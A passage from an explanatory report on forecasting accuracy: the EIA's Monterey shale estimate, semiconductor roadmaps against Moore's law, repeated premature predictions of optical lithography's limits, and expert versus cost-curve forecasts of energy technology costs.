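The EIA had already failed to foresee the shale boom, as Gruenspecht acknowledged in the letter to *Nature*, so correcting its 2014 forecast for past errors would have meant raising it. That would have improved the forecast of the total but worsened those for the Barnett and Fayetteville.

### The Monterey shale

Closer examination did expose a large official error in California. The EIA had estimated that the Monterey shale contained two-thirds of the country's technically recoverable tight oil, which companies extract by fracturing dense rock. Hughes challenged the estimate in a 2013 report, *Drilling California*. The EIA later cut that estimate by 96%, according to the author's note to Hughes's article in Resilience. If the estimates for other formations stayed the same, the revision removed about 64% of the national total.

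The revised figure was also an estimate, so it does not prove that Hughes was right. Later production is better evidence. The EIA's 2024 figures list seven main sources of tight oil, and the Monterey is not among them. All the unlisted formations together produced 0.33 million barrels a day, under 4% of US tight oil. High costs or state regulation could also have limited drilling in California, but by then the techniques that transformed the Marcellus and Haynesville had been available for more than a decade without making the Monterey a major producer.

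## Did the semiconductor roadmaps outpredict Moore's law?

On the whole, the semiconductor roadmaps did not outpredict Moore's law. For more than two decades the chip industry published *technology roadmaps*, dated tables of the technical values it expected or needed to reach. The roadmaps based their pace on Moore's law, so they often repeated its forecast. The engineers' own additions had mixed results. Their 2005 projection of processor speeds was ten times too high by 2017, and they warned of a barrier at 100 nanometres only a few years before the industry passed it.

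### Moore's law in 1965 and 1975

Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, up to the point where flaws ruin too many chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip at this lowest-cost point had doubled about once a year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to about 65,000 by 1975.

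In 1975 Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. His first forecast was a trend model, but the revision was partly bottom-up, because he split past growth into the effects of larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts, and argued that layouts had little room left to improve.

A third version, with a doubling every 18 months, later became popular. Over 15 years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 181. Anyone who scores Moore's law therefore has to say which version they mean.

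### How the industry made its roadmaps

Moore also chaired the committee behind the first national roadmap in the United States. Spencer and Seidel, in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe a three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government split into 11 working groups. Each group covered one area, such as chip design or lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). The groups revised a draft until they agreed on what the industry would need over the next 15 years.

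For the 1994 roadmap, the organisers assumed that chip complexity would keep growing fourfold every three years, which is Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months. Many experts doubted this, but they couldn't agree on how fast growth would slow, so the organisers kept the old rate.

The roadmap became international in 1998. The *Executive Summary* (2001) of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) drew on 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States, who worked in 12 groups. Its tables listed required values up to 2016 and used colours to show how ready the industry was. White meant that engineers knew of a manufacturing method and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that they knew of none. Engineers called a run of red cells the "red brick wall".

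A central committee drew up the main table, and the working groups then filled in the details. The committee based its targets partly on the commercial value of keeping up the historical pace. It described them as a "top-down business incentive" to offset the groups' tendency to be conservative.

Despite their detail, the roadmaps were mostly top-down forecasts. The committee started with the overall improvement Moore's law predicted and worked out what each process step had to achieve. If the industry met those targets, that would support Moore's law but add little evidence of the engineers' own foresight.

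### Forecasts that help themselves come true

A roadmap can also make its own forecasts more likely to come true. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment at about the same time. A shared date lets every supplier plan for the same year, which helps them avoid finishing before there are customers or so late that they lose them. Spencer and Seidel report that many organisations used the 1992 roadmap to set their development plans and decide where to invest.

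Rivalry can even make a forecast too slow, because companies that expect their competitors to meet the published date have a reason to beat it. The 1994 roadmap projected that features would shrink by 30% every three years, but companies achieved this in two. The 2000 update, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, brought the 130-nanometre generation forward from 2002 to 2001 because the industry was ahead of schedule.

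Coordination cannot be the whole explanation for Moore's law, which had already held for 27 years when the first roadmap appeared. Putting a date in the roadmap also did not guarantee that the industry would meet it. The 2001 edition scheduled a move to 450-millimetre wafers, the silicon discs on which companies make chips, for 2013. Larger wafers hold more chips. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) brought the date forward to 2012. The change would have required expensive new equipment throughout the factory, and the industry still uses 300-millimetre wafers.

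### The 1992 table and the chips of 2007

The first US roadmap ran to 2007, so its forecasts for that year can be compared with the 2007 figures in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Executive Summary* (2007). The *Executive Summary* warns that some of these figures might be slightly ahead of actual practice.

| | Projected in 1992 for 2007 | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 100 nm | 65 nm |
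| Memory per DRAM chip | 16 gigabits | 2 gigabits |
| Area of a DRAM chip | 1,000 mm² | under 93 mm² |
| Area of a processor | 1,250 mm² | 310 mm² |
| Wafer diameter | 200–400 mm | 300 mm |

The engineers were too cautious about feature size. In their 1992 table, they projected 120 nanometres for 2004, but the industry reached 90 that year. The engineers were far too optimistic about memory per chip, mainly because they expected chips to become huge. The 2007 DRAM chip held at least 21 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 16 for the projected chip, but manufacturers kept chips small to keep them cheap. The projected processor was also too large for the lithography machines of 2007, which could print at most 858 square millimetres at once.

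The memory forecast was Moore's law at the 18-month rate. A DRAM chip held 16 megabits in 1992, and five fourfold increases bring that to 16 gigabits. Moore's two-year rate would have given about 2.8 gigabits, much closer to the actual 2. The engineers' extra knowledge did not help them foresee the slowdown. Still, comparing their forecast with the two-year rate is slightly unfair, because memory had been growing at the faster rate for years and few people in 1992 would have chosen the slower one.

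### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how engineers could raise it by shrinking transistors without making chips hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C V² f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed.

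Suppose engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by 1.4. Capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power then falls by half, since

(1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4 ≈ 1/2.

Under Dennard scaling, a transistor's power use and area both halve with each generation, so each square millimetre of the chip produces as much heat as before. This let the industry make chips faster without making them hotter.

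The rule fails when voltage stops falling. With the voltage fixed, each transistor in the example uses as much power as before in half the area, so heat per square millimetre doubles. If designers also use the relatively high voltage to make the transistors switch even faster, heat per square millimetre is multiplied by the cube of the scaling factor, or 2.7, according to a table in the lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design*.

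Voltage stopped falling mainly because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, engineers must lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on. Lowering the threshold by roughly a tenth of a volt increases leakage about tenfold. A second kind of leakage appeared as the insulating layer under the gate, the electrode that switches the transistor, became only a few atoms thick and electrons began to tunnel through it.

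Engineers knew about the threshold problem from the start, and Dennard and colleagues wrote in 1974 that this property of transistors did not scale as desired. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004 and judged that both kinds of leakage would remain manageable until then. That was a good forecast, since speeds stalled almost exactly then.

### The clock-speed forecasts

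The roadmaps did not use this knowledge in their projections of clock speed. The table gives the projected speeds in gigahertz from three editions.

| Year | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 |

The 2005 projection was already too high in its first year. The roadmap put clock speed at 5.2 GHz, while *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives 3.8 GHz for a current processor. Yet the engineers had raised their long-range figures since 2001. In July 2005 Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, called the new proposal "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling (*Chip Industry Entering New Era*, 2005).

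The figures came from a simple component model. It assumed that from 2007 on, one clock cycle would last as long as it takes 12 inverters (the simplest logic circuits) to switch one after another. Another working group expected transistor delay to fall by 14.7% a year, so clock speed would grow by about 17.2% a year (1 / (1 − 0.147) ≈ 1.172). That rate was close to the historical improvement in transistors, so the model combined an engineering calculation with an extended trend.

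In 2007 the designers cut the projected annual growth in clock speed from 17.2% to about 8% and nearly halved the starting point. They explained that actual speeds had been slowing and that an affordable chip could use at most 200 watts. Over ten years, 17.2% growth multiplies speed by 4.9, while 8% growth multiplies it by 2.2. The 2005 edition projected 45.5 GHz for 2017, 4.6 times the 9.9 GHz projected in the 2007 edition. In proportional terms, the lower starting point and the slower growth each account for about half of that gap.

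Intel's fastest mainstream desktop processor at the start of 2017 reached 4.5 GHz in short bursts. The 2005 projection was about ten times that speed and the 2007 projection about twice that speed. By 2013, according to the ITRS's *IRC Overview*, the designers had reduced growth in clock speed to 4% a year. Intel's peak speeds rose from 3.8 GHz in 2005 to 5.3 GHz in 2020 and 6.2 GHz in 2024, an average increase of about 2.6% a year.

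The engineers' main error was to calculate how fast a transistor could switch, but not how fast a whole chip could run without overheating. The 2005 edition had a separate section on power, but the designers didn't add a power limit to the clock-speed model until 2007. They still expected transistors to improve by 17% a year. Chipmakers used the improvement in other ways, especially by putting several processor cores on each chip.

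A trend model would have done even worse. By Young's figures, clock speed rose from 100 MHz in 1991 to 2 GHz in 2001, or 35% a year. Extending that growth gives about 180 GHz for 2016, compared with the 2001 roadmap's 28.8 GHz. Engineers outside the roadmap also relied on the trend. When the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, the book chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems* noted that speeds had doubled every three years and forecast 10 GHz within five years. Neither method allowed for the structural break when Dennard scaling ended, although the engineers understood its causes.

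### Were the old figures forecasts or targets?

These numbers could be defended as targets. The 2001 edition's introduction says the writers compiled it "in the spirit of a challenge", to identify what the industry had to develop to stay on Moore's law. They warned readers not to treat every number as certain. The industry might reach a red value late or never, because engineers might find a way to do without it. The transistor projections behind the 2007 edition also started from targets for performance and leakage, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008).

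But the foreword to the 2001 edition also says that the document "predicts the main trends" in the industry, and the notes to its tables call the dates "current best estimates". Readers could reasonably use the numbers as forecasts, and suppliers had to. The numbers are best described as conditional projections of the speeds chips would reach if the industry kept improving transistors at the old rate and used the whole gain to raise clock speed, but the second condition was not met.

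This defence is a better argument for the engineers' honesty than for the usefulness of their numbers. A target is useful if reaching it is possible and worth the cost. A 45 GHz processor would have needed far more cooling than customers would pay for, so suppliers who planned for one were preparing for a product that nobody would build.

### Transistor counts and the 100-nanometre barrier

Transistor counts stayed much closer to the roadmap's projections than clock speeds did. The 2001 edition projected 8.8 billion transistors for a high-performance processor in 2016. Intel's largest server processor that year had about 7.2 billion, and Nvidia's P100 graphics processor had 15.3 billion on a chip about twice the size the roadmap assumed. The same edition's clock-speed projection for 2016 was about seven times too high.

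Moore's law did about as well as the roadmap. Young gives 42 million transistors for a 2001 processor, and doubling that every two years gives 7.6 billion for 2016. The match is partly luck, because starting from a larger 2001 chip would have given a larger answer. The roadmap started higher, at 276 million, but its count doubled only every three years. These differences nearly offset each other, so this comparison cannot show which method was better.

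Transistor density is a stricter test because a company cannot raise it by making a bigger chip. The 2005 edition projected 72 million transistors per square millimetre for 2020. Nvidia's A100, released that year, had about 66 million, and Apple's M1, made with a newer process, had more than 130 million.

Many engineers had feared a barrier at about 100 nanometres. The 1999 roadmap warned that this "100 nm wall" could stop further shrinking by 2005, because the industry lacked solutions for many requirements at that size. While preparing the 2001 edition, the working groups concluded that the industry could hit the wall as early as 2003. Instead, manufacturers reached 90 nanometres in 2004 and 65 in about 2007.

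The engineers identified the obstacles correctly. One was current leaking through the thin insulating layer under the gate, and the 2001 edition suggested that chips might need a new insulating material by about 2005. Researchers had been working on the problem since the mid-1990s, and Intel introduced a new material in 2007. Manufacturers also stretched the silicon crystal to let current flow more easily, and later changed the transistor's shape so that the gate surrounded the channel on three sides.

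A red cell meant that nobody knew a solution yet, not that nobody would find one. Readers who took the wall of red cells as a prediction were wrong, but so were those who ignored red cells altogether. Leakage did not stop transistors from shrinking, but it helped stop clock speeds from rising, so knowing the obstacle was not enough to predict which trend would break. Engineers made similar mistakes about the limits of optical lithography.

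### Gate length, density and cost since 2015

Gate length, the distance that current travels under the gate, shrank more slowly than the roadmaps forecast. The 2005 edition gave a length of 32 nanometres for 2005 and forecast 6 for 2020. The 2013 edition dated the 32-nanometre gate to 2009 and forecast 5 nanometres only for 2028. The last edition of the international roadmap, in 2015, predicted that gates would stop shrinking at about 10 nanometres after 2021, because further reductions would not be worth the cost. It predicted that companies would keep adding transistors by turning them on end and stacking them in layers.

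Manufacturing process names are a poor check on that prediction. In 2003, companies were already announcing "90 nm" production when the half-pitch of their chips (half the distance between neighbouring wires) was 110 to 120 nanometres. Today's "2-nanometre" label does not describe the size of any part of the transistor.

Transistor density is still rising in 2026, but more slowly than Moore's law implies. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, started volume production of its 3-nanometre process at the end of 2022 and of its 2-nanometre process about three years later. By TSMC's figures, the newer process fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area. Doubling every two years would have given an increase of 183% over three years.

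Transistor counts have grown faster than density because companies now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's A100 had 54 billion transistors in 2020, and its Rubin processor has 336 billion in 2026, a doubling every 2.3 years. Moore's law has therefore slowed only a little when measured by transistors per product, but a great deal when measured by density.

Cost per transistor is the measure closest to what Moore described in 1965, but it is hard to track because manufacturers keep their costs confidential. The 2007 roadmap assumed that it would keep falling by 29% a year. Many industry estimates suggest that it has fallen little since about 2012, though some manufacturers dispute this. Each new process needs more steps and more expensive machines, which raises the cost of a finished wafer. A 15% gain in density lowers the cost per transistor only if the wafer's cost rises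 by less than 15%.

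## Why did engineers keep predicting the end of optical lithography too early?

Engineers predicted the end of optical lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, too early because they calculated its limit from the lenses, chemicals and factory methods of the day. Around 1977, experts put the limit at 1,440 nanometres, but by 2007 chipmakers were printing 45-nanometre features with light. Optical lithography reached a practical limit soon afterwards, and its successor, extreme-ultraviolet lithography, entered production 13 years later than one of its leading developers had forecast.

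### The resolution formula

To print one layer of a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and a lens projects the pattern onto the wafer. A developer washes away the exposed resist, and the resist that remains acts as a stencil for the next step. The smallest feature the machine can print is

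R = k₁λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the resist, the mask and the angle of the lighting.

Burn Lin's *Marching of the microlithography horses* describes an early machine with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.28 and a k₁ of 0.8. Its smallest feature was 0.8 × 436 / 0.28, or about 1,250 nanometres. Later machines used light of 193 nanometres and held water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35. According to *FAB Expectations*, an article from the optics society SPIE, k₁ cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. At that limit, the smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

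That is 35 times smaller than the early machine's feature. The shorter wavelength contributed a factor of 2.3, the better k₁ a factor of 3.2 and the larger aperture a factor of 4.8. The experts of the 1970s had expected nearly all further progress to come from shorter wavelengths.

### The limit of 1977

Rebecca Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, investigated why the engineers were wrong. She collected the research costs and sales of every project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986. She also interviewed more than 100 people in the industry and sent them her draft histories to correct.

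In 1977, the experts assumed a k₁ of 1.0 and a numerical aperture of 0.167. With the 436-nanometre light then in use, those values gave a smallest feature of about 2,600 nanometres. The experts doubted that manufacturers could use wavelengths much below 240 nanometres, so they put the final limit at 1.0 × 240 / 0.167, or about 1,440 nanometres.

The figure for the aperture looked like a consequence of optics. A wider lens prints finer features but keeps them sharp over a shorter distance above and below the wafer's surface. This distance, the depth of focus, is

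depth of focus = 0.5λ / NA².

Chipmakers wanted a depth of focus three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1.0, that requires

0.5λ / NA² = 3λ / NA, so NA = 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.167.

The wavelength cancels out, so no change of light source could relax the constraint. But the 3 in the equation described what chipmakers needed at the time. By 1994 engineers at the leading factories had learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to the feature size. Replacing the 3 with a 1 allows an aperture of 0.5 and lowers the limit to 480 nanometres.

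Lenses and resists improved too. The standard machines of the 1970s projected the pattern with mirrors, whose aperture could hardly exceed 0.167. From 1978 manufacturers sold machines with glass lenses, and Nikon and Canon soon made those lenses much larger. Better resists and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Tripling the aperture and halving k₁ cuts the limit sixfold, from 1,440 to 240 nanometres, at the same assumed wavelength.

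The 1977 limit was a bottom-up estimate that combined separate estimates of wavelength, aperture and k₁. The experts allowed for a shorter wavelength but kept the aperture and k₁ at their current values. Engineers then improved both, so the two errors compounded. Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led people to mistake current performance for an absolute limit. This is plausible, though she conducted the interviews a decade after the first predictions. She also chose the case because the predictions had failed, so it is not evidence of how often engineers are right about limits.

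### Three decades of predictions

Similar predictions continued into the 2000s. In the table, the figures for 1975 and 1987 come from Lin, and those for 1977 and 1994 from Henderson. The early 1980s and 1990 figures come from Webre (1990), in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, a Congressional Budget Office study. The 2002 figure, from Semiconductor Digest, applies only to 193-nanometre light. Lin also gives the sizes that factories later printed.

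| Date of prediction | Supposed limit | Later printed with light |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,000 nm | 750 nm by 1987 |
| About 1977 | 1,440 nm | 750 nm by 1987 |
| Early 1980s | 1,000 nm | 750 nm by 1987 |
| 1987 | 180 nm | 45 nm by 2007 |
| 1990 | 250–300 nm | 45 nm by 2007 |
| 1994 | 200 nm | 45 nm by 2007 |
| 2002 | 65–70 nm | 45 nm by 2007 |

The 1975 prediction probably referred to an older kind of machine that had no lens between the mask and the wafer. The 1987 figure was Lin's own, and it was bold at the time. He later called it too pessimistic because he had not expected factories to polish wafers flat between steps, which reduced the depth of focus they needed from 650 nanometres to less than 200. His next estimate, 130 nanometres, was also too high, again because he overestimated the depth of focus that factories would need and underestimated future lenses.

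Not everyone expected an early end. Webre reports that in 1990 most American chipmakers correctly thought optical lithography would last beyond 2000. In *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it* (2005), Fabian Pease even expected engineers to stretch it to 10-nanometre features with new techniques and massive computation. Donis Flagello later reported in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were printing features a twentieth of the wavelength in size, or about 10 nanometres. Pease had come very close to predicting this, although Flagello wrote that "nobody predicted this".

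For a while, a simple trend model would have been more accurate than the calculated limits. Features shrank from roughly 5,000 nanometres in 1975 to 750 in 1987, or about 15% a year. Extending that rate gives 32 nanometres for 2007, fairly close to the actual 45, but about 5 nanometres for 2019, finer than even that year's extreme-ultraviolet machines could print in one exposure. This is a rough hindcast from only two data points.

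A trend in feature size also does not show which machine will print the features. Engineers who expected light to be replaced combined both methods. They used the trend to estimate when chipmakers would need smaller features, and they inferred from the calculated limit that light could not print them. The trend was roughly right, but light could print smaller features than the limit allowed.

### What the predictions cost

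Companies and governments spent heavily on replacements for optical lithography. Henderson reports that IBM alone had invested more than $1 billion in X-ray lithography by 1994. According to Webre, US agencies were spending $25 million to $30 million a year on it in 1990. Webre also lists seven particle accelerators in Japan that were built or planned for X-ray lithography. A German company set up to sell such accelerators closed for lack of buyers.

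X-rays have much shorter wavelengths than visible or ultraviolet light, but X-ray systems had no lens to shrink the image. The mask's features therefore had to be as small as the circuit's, while those on optical masks could be four or five times larger. An accelerator to produce the X-rays, with its printing stations and building, would have cost $75 million to $85 million, and one fault in it could have stopped the whole factory. The required feature size also kept shrinking. Engineers designed the first X-ray machines for features of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres, but by 1994 a replacement for optical lithography had to print features of about 100 nanometres.

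Electron beams had better resolution from the start. Pease notes that researchers used them to draw 10-nanometre features in 1963. But a beam that draws a circuit piece by piece is slow, and packing more electrons into it makes them repel one another and blur the pattern. Electron beams became a standard tool for making masks instead. John VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, records that Canon gave up on X-rays in 2001 and Nikon on electron projection in 2005.

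Some of this spending was a reasonable precaution. If optical lithography had stalled at 250 nanometres, a chipmaker with no alternative would have been in serious trouble, and Canon expected its X-ray work to help with extreme ultraviolet. But the predictions made the need look more urgent than it was, and they did not help the industry choose the right alternative. In 1997 a task force at SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked extreme ultraviolet fourth, behind X-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

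### The limit that did arrive

The engineers who expected a limit were eventually right. SPIE's *The road to extreme-ultraviolet lithography* puts the limit at about 40 nanometres for a single exposure using water immersion and a numerical aperture of 1.35. To print finer patterns, manufacturers split a dense pattern between two or more masks and printed the parts one after another.

Extra exposures take time and materials, and each can introduce a defect or misalignment. VerWey cites an estimate by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines, that a "7-nanometre" generation chip needs 34 lithography steps with the older light but only nine with extreme ultraviolet. ASML has a commercial interest in that comparison, but its customers have paid very high prices to avoid the extra steps.

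Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, lasers vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second. The light source was the hardest part to develop, because a weak one exposes too few wafers to pay for the machine. Engineers needed 250 watts of power to expose 125 wafers an hour, according to ASML's own history, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022).

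Jos Benschop, who started ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography programme in 1997, forecast volume production in 2006, but the first products arrived in 2019. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*, the industry had expected EUV to be ready for the 45-nanometre generation, then for 28, and then for 16 and 14. VerWey reports that suppliers quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001, but the first pre-production system cost $120 million in 2010.

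Insiders therefore underestimated optical lithography and expected its replacement to be ready earlier than it was. The two errors were connected, because each improvement in optical lithography made replacing it less urgent. Some sceptics were too pessimistic about the replacement. In 2005 Pease called it irrational to keep pursuing extreme ultraviolet lithography and saw no prospect of it displacing optical lithography within a decade. The ten-year forecast was correct, but today's most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet.

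### Laws of physics and limits of components

Part of the resolution formula really is a law of physics. Kurt Ronse (2006), in *Optical lithography*, explains that a mask with fine repeating lines splits light into several beams. If the lines repeat at a distance P, the first side beam leaves at an angle α, where

sin α = λ / P.

The lens must collect at least two beams to reproduce the lines, because one beam carries no information about their spacing. If the light strikes the mask head-on, the lens catches the side beam only when λ/P is at most NA. A line is half as wide as P, so the narrowest line is 0.5λ/NA. Engineers can also tilt the light so that the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. This doubles the angle the lens can accept between the beams and reduces the narrowest line to 0.25λ/NA.

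For repeating lines printed in one exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the material between the lens and the wafer, which is 1 for air and about 1.45 for water. With a k₁ of 0.25 and an aperture of 1, the 240-nanometre light that experts considered in 1977 could print 60-nanometre lines. Nobody could have built such a machine then, but the whole difference between 60 and 1,440 nanometres came from components and methods that people could improve.

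By 2008 lenses had little room left to improve. With 193-nanometre light in water, the best real lens could print lines of 36 nanometres, and a perfect lens would print lines of 33. Further progress required a shorter wavelength, a different liquid or more than one exposure. Multiple exposures can place lines closer together on the finished chip because the diffraction limit applies to each exposure separately.

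A forecaster can use this distinction by comparing each input's current value with its physical limit. A large gap means the technology could improve a lot, but not that it will improve quickly or cheaply. For example, Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first extreme-ultraviolet images in 1986, 33 years before the first products.

Today's extreme-ultraviolet machines have apertures of 0.33 and 0.55, which allow lines of about 10 and 6 nanometres at a k₁ of 0.25. At the same wavelength, a perfect system in a vacuum could reach 3.4 nanometres. Engineers are still working on the components. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) describes a $150 million award for a prototype laser that should provide more powerful extreme-ultraviolet light. TechInsights' *Are there no more wavelengths?* reports a proposal to print patterns with helium atoms instead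 of light.

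## Who predicted energy technology costs better, experts or cost curves?

Cost curves predicted energy technology costs better than experts did in the first systematic comparison of the two, but both underestimated how fast costs would fall. The study covered only six technologies over at most ten years. A cost curve may also need a forecast of how much people will build, and it cannot show which of several designs will be cheapest, so engineering models remain useful.

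### Two kinds of cost curve

Theodore Wright proposed the experience curve in 1936. If Q is cumulative production,

cost = aQ^(−b),

where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the percentage saved with each doubling, called the learning rate, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to an exponent b of about 0.32. Four doublings of cumulative production, a sixteenfold increase, then cut the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41% of its starting level. A young industry can achieve that increase quickly, but a mature one cannot.

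In the rival model, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much companies produce. Researchers call this Moore's law too, by analogy with computer chips:

cost = c₀e^(−mt),

where c₀ is the cost today, m the rate of decline and t the time in years.

The two models are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g, then Q = Q₀e^(gt), and the experience curve becomes

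cost = aQ₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt).

This is a constant annual decline with m equal to bg. Way, Ives and colleagues report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by 44% a year for 30 years, doubling every 1.9 years. At that pace, a learning rate of 20% would lower the cost by about 11% a year. The actual decline was close to 10% a year, and a curve based on time alone would fit it about as well.

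The models give different forecasts once growth slows. If cumulative production grew by only 10% a year, the same experience curve would imply a cost decline of about 3% a year, while the time-based curve would still imply 11%.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran hindcasts of Wright's law, Moore's law and four other proposed laws on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They also found that production tends to grow exponentially, which explains why the two laws performed so similarly. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. The two models' forecast errors were usually similar in direction and size.

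The choice between Wright's law and a time trend matters more for policy than for accuracy on past data. If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make solar power cheaper by paying for more panels. If costs fall with time regardless of production, the government could wait and buy the panels later at a lower price.

### Why the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a realistic range for the time-based model's cost forecasts by treating cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random shock.

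Let K be the typical size of a shock, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m past annual changes. The forecast for τ years ahead then has two sources of error. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, which contributes τ²K²/m. In total,

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

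Suppose a product costs $100 today and the forecaster has data on 20 past annual cost changes, with an average decline of 10% and a typical shock of 10%. The range in the table is one standard deviation either side of the central forecast, so it should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $81–$100 |
| 10 | $35 | $24–$51 |
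| 20 | $12 | $6–$23 |

At first, most of the forecast error comes from the shocks. After 20 years, when the horizon is as long as the record, the error in the estimated drift contributes as much. Farmer and Lafond's full model also carries part of each year's shock into the next, which widens the forecast ranges.

They tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies. They divided each error by the size the formula predicted so that they could compare volatile technologies with stable ones and short forecasts with long ones. The rescaled errors followed roughly the same distribution, so a forecaster can estimate in advance how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. This works only if the average rate of cost decline and the size of cost shocks stay similar to what they were in the past.

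### Experts against models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested experts and cost curves on the same six energy technologies. They assembled 25 datasets from expert elicitations run between 2007 and 2016. They also made forecasts from various past years with four statistical models, which related cost either to installed capacity or to time. They then compared the experts' and the models' forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

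Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the 2019 cost, Way explains in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. Some of the four models did better than others. The models' median forecasts were also closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

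Both methods were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the energy sector, as government policies and market forces sped up progress. The models extrapolated the past rate of cost decline, and the experts did not foresee the acceleration.

The result is good evidence against relying on experts' cost ranges, but weaker evidence that models are generally better. The same policies and markets affected several of the technologies, so the six results are not independent tests. Some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost. The comparison also could not include new technologies, for which forecasters depend most on experts, because models need a record of past costs.

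Experts seem to have remained overconfident. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies and found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. The models' forecasts were lower than the experts' for more modular technologies, which factories can produce in many identical units, and higher for less modular ones. This fits the earlier contrast between solar panels and nuclear plants.

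Experts may also hesitate to forecast a steep cost decline even when the trend supports one. Gambhir, who wrote a review of cost forecasting, told Quartz in 2021 that experts who predict an 80% fall within ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room". According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, asking experts to rate a technology's complexity may work better than asking them to estimate its future cost.

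### The wind surveys of 2015 and 2020

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California asked specialists in 2015 about the future cost of electricity from wind, and ran a similar survey in 2020. Wiser, Rand and Seel (2021) report the results in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. Costs fell much faster between the surveys than the first group had expected, so the experts surveyed in 2020 put 2050 costs at about half the level predicted in 2015.

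This was a large error, but a forecast from an experience curve might have been about as wrong. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that the learning rate for onshore wind averaged 35% to 46% over the five years before the second survey, two to four times the long-term rate. Suppose a forecaster had used a long-term rate of 15% when the true rate for the next doubling was 40%. The forecast cost would have been 85% of the starting cost and the actual cost 60%, making the forecast 42% too high.

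The new survey is still cautious compared with past trends. Its experts expect wind costs to fall 37% to 49% by 2050, or about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, whereas Way and colleagues put the historical decline near 10% a year. A slower decline would be reasonable under Wright's law if wind power grew more slowly. But if the experts have again wrongly assumed that rapid progress is over, their cost forecast will again be too high.

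### Cost curves with artificial limits

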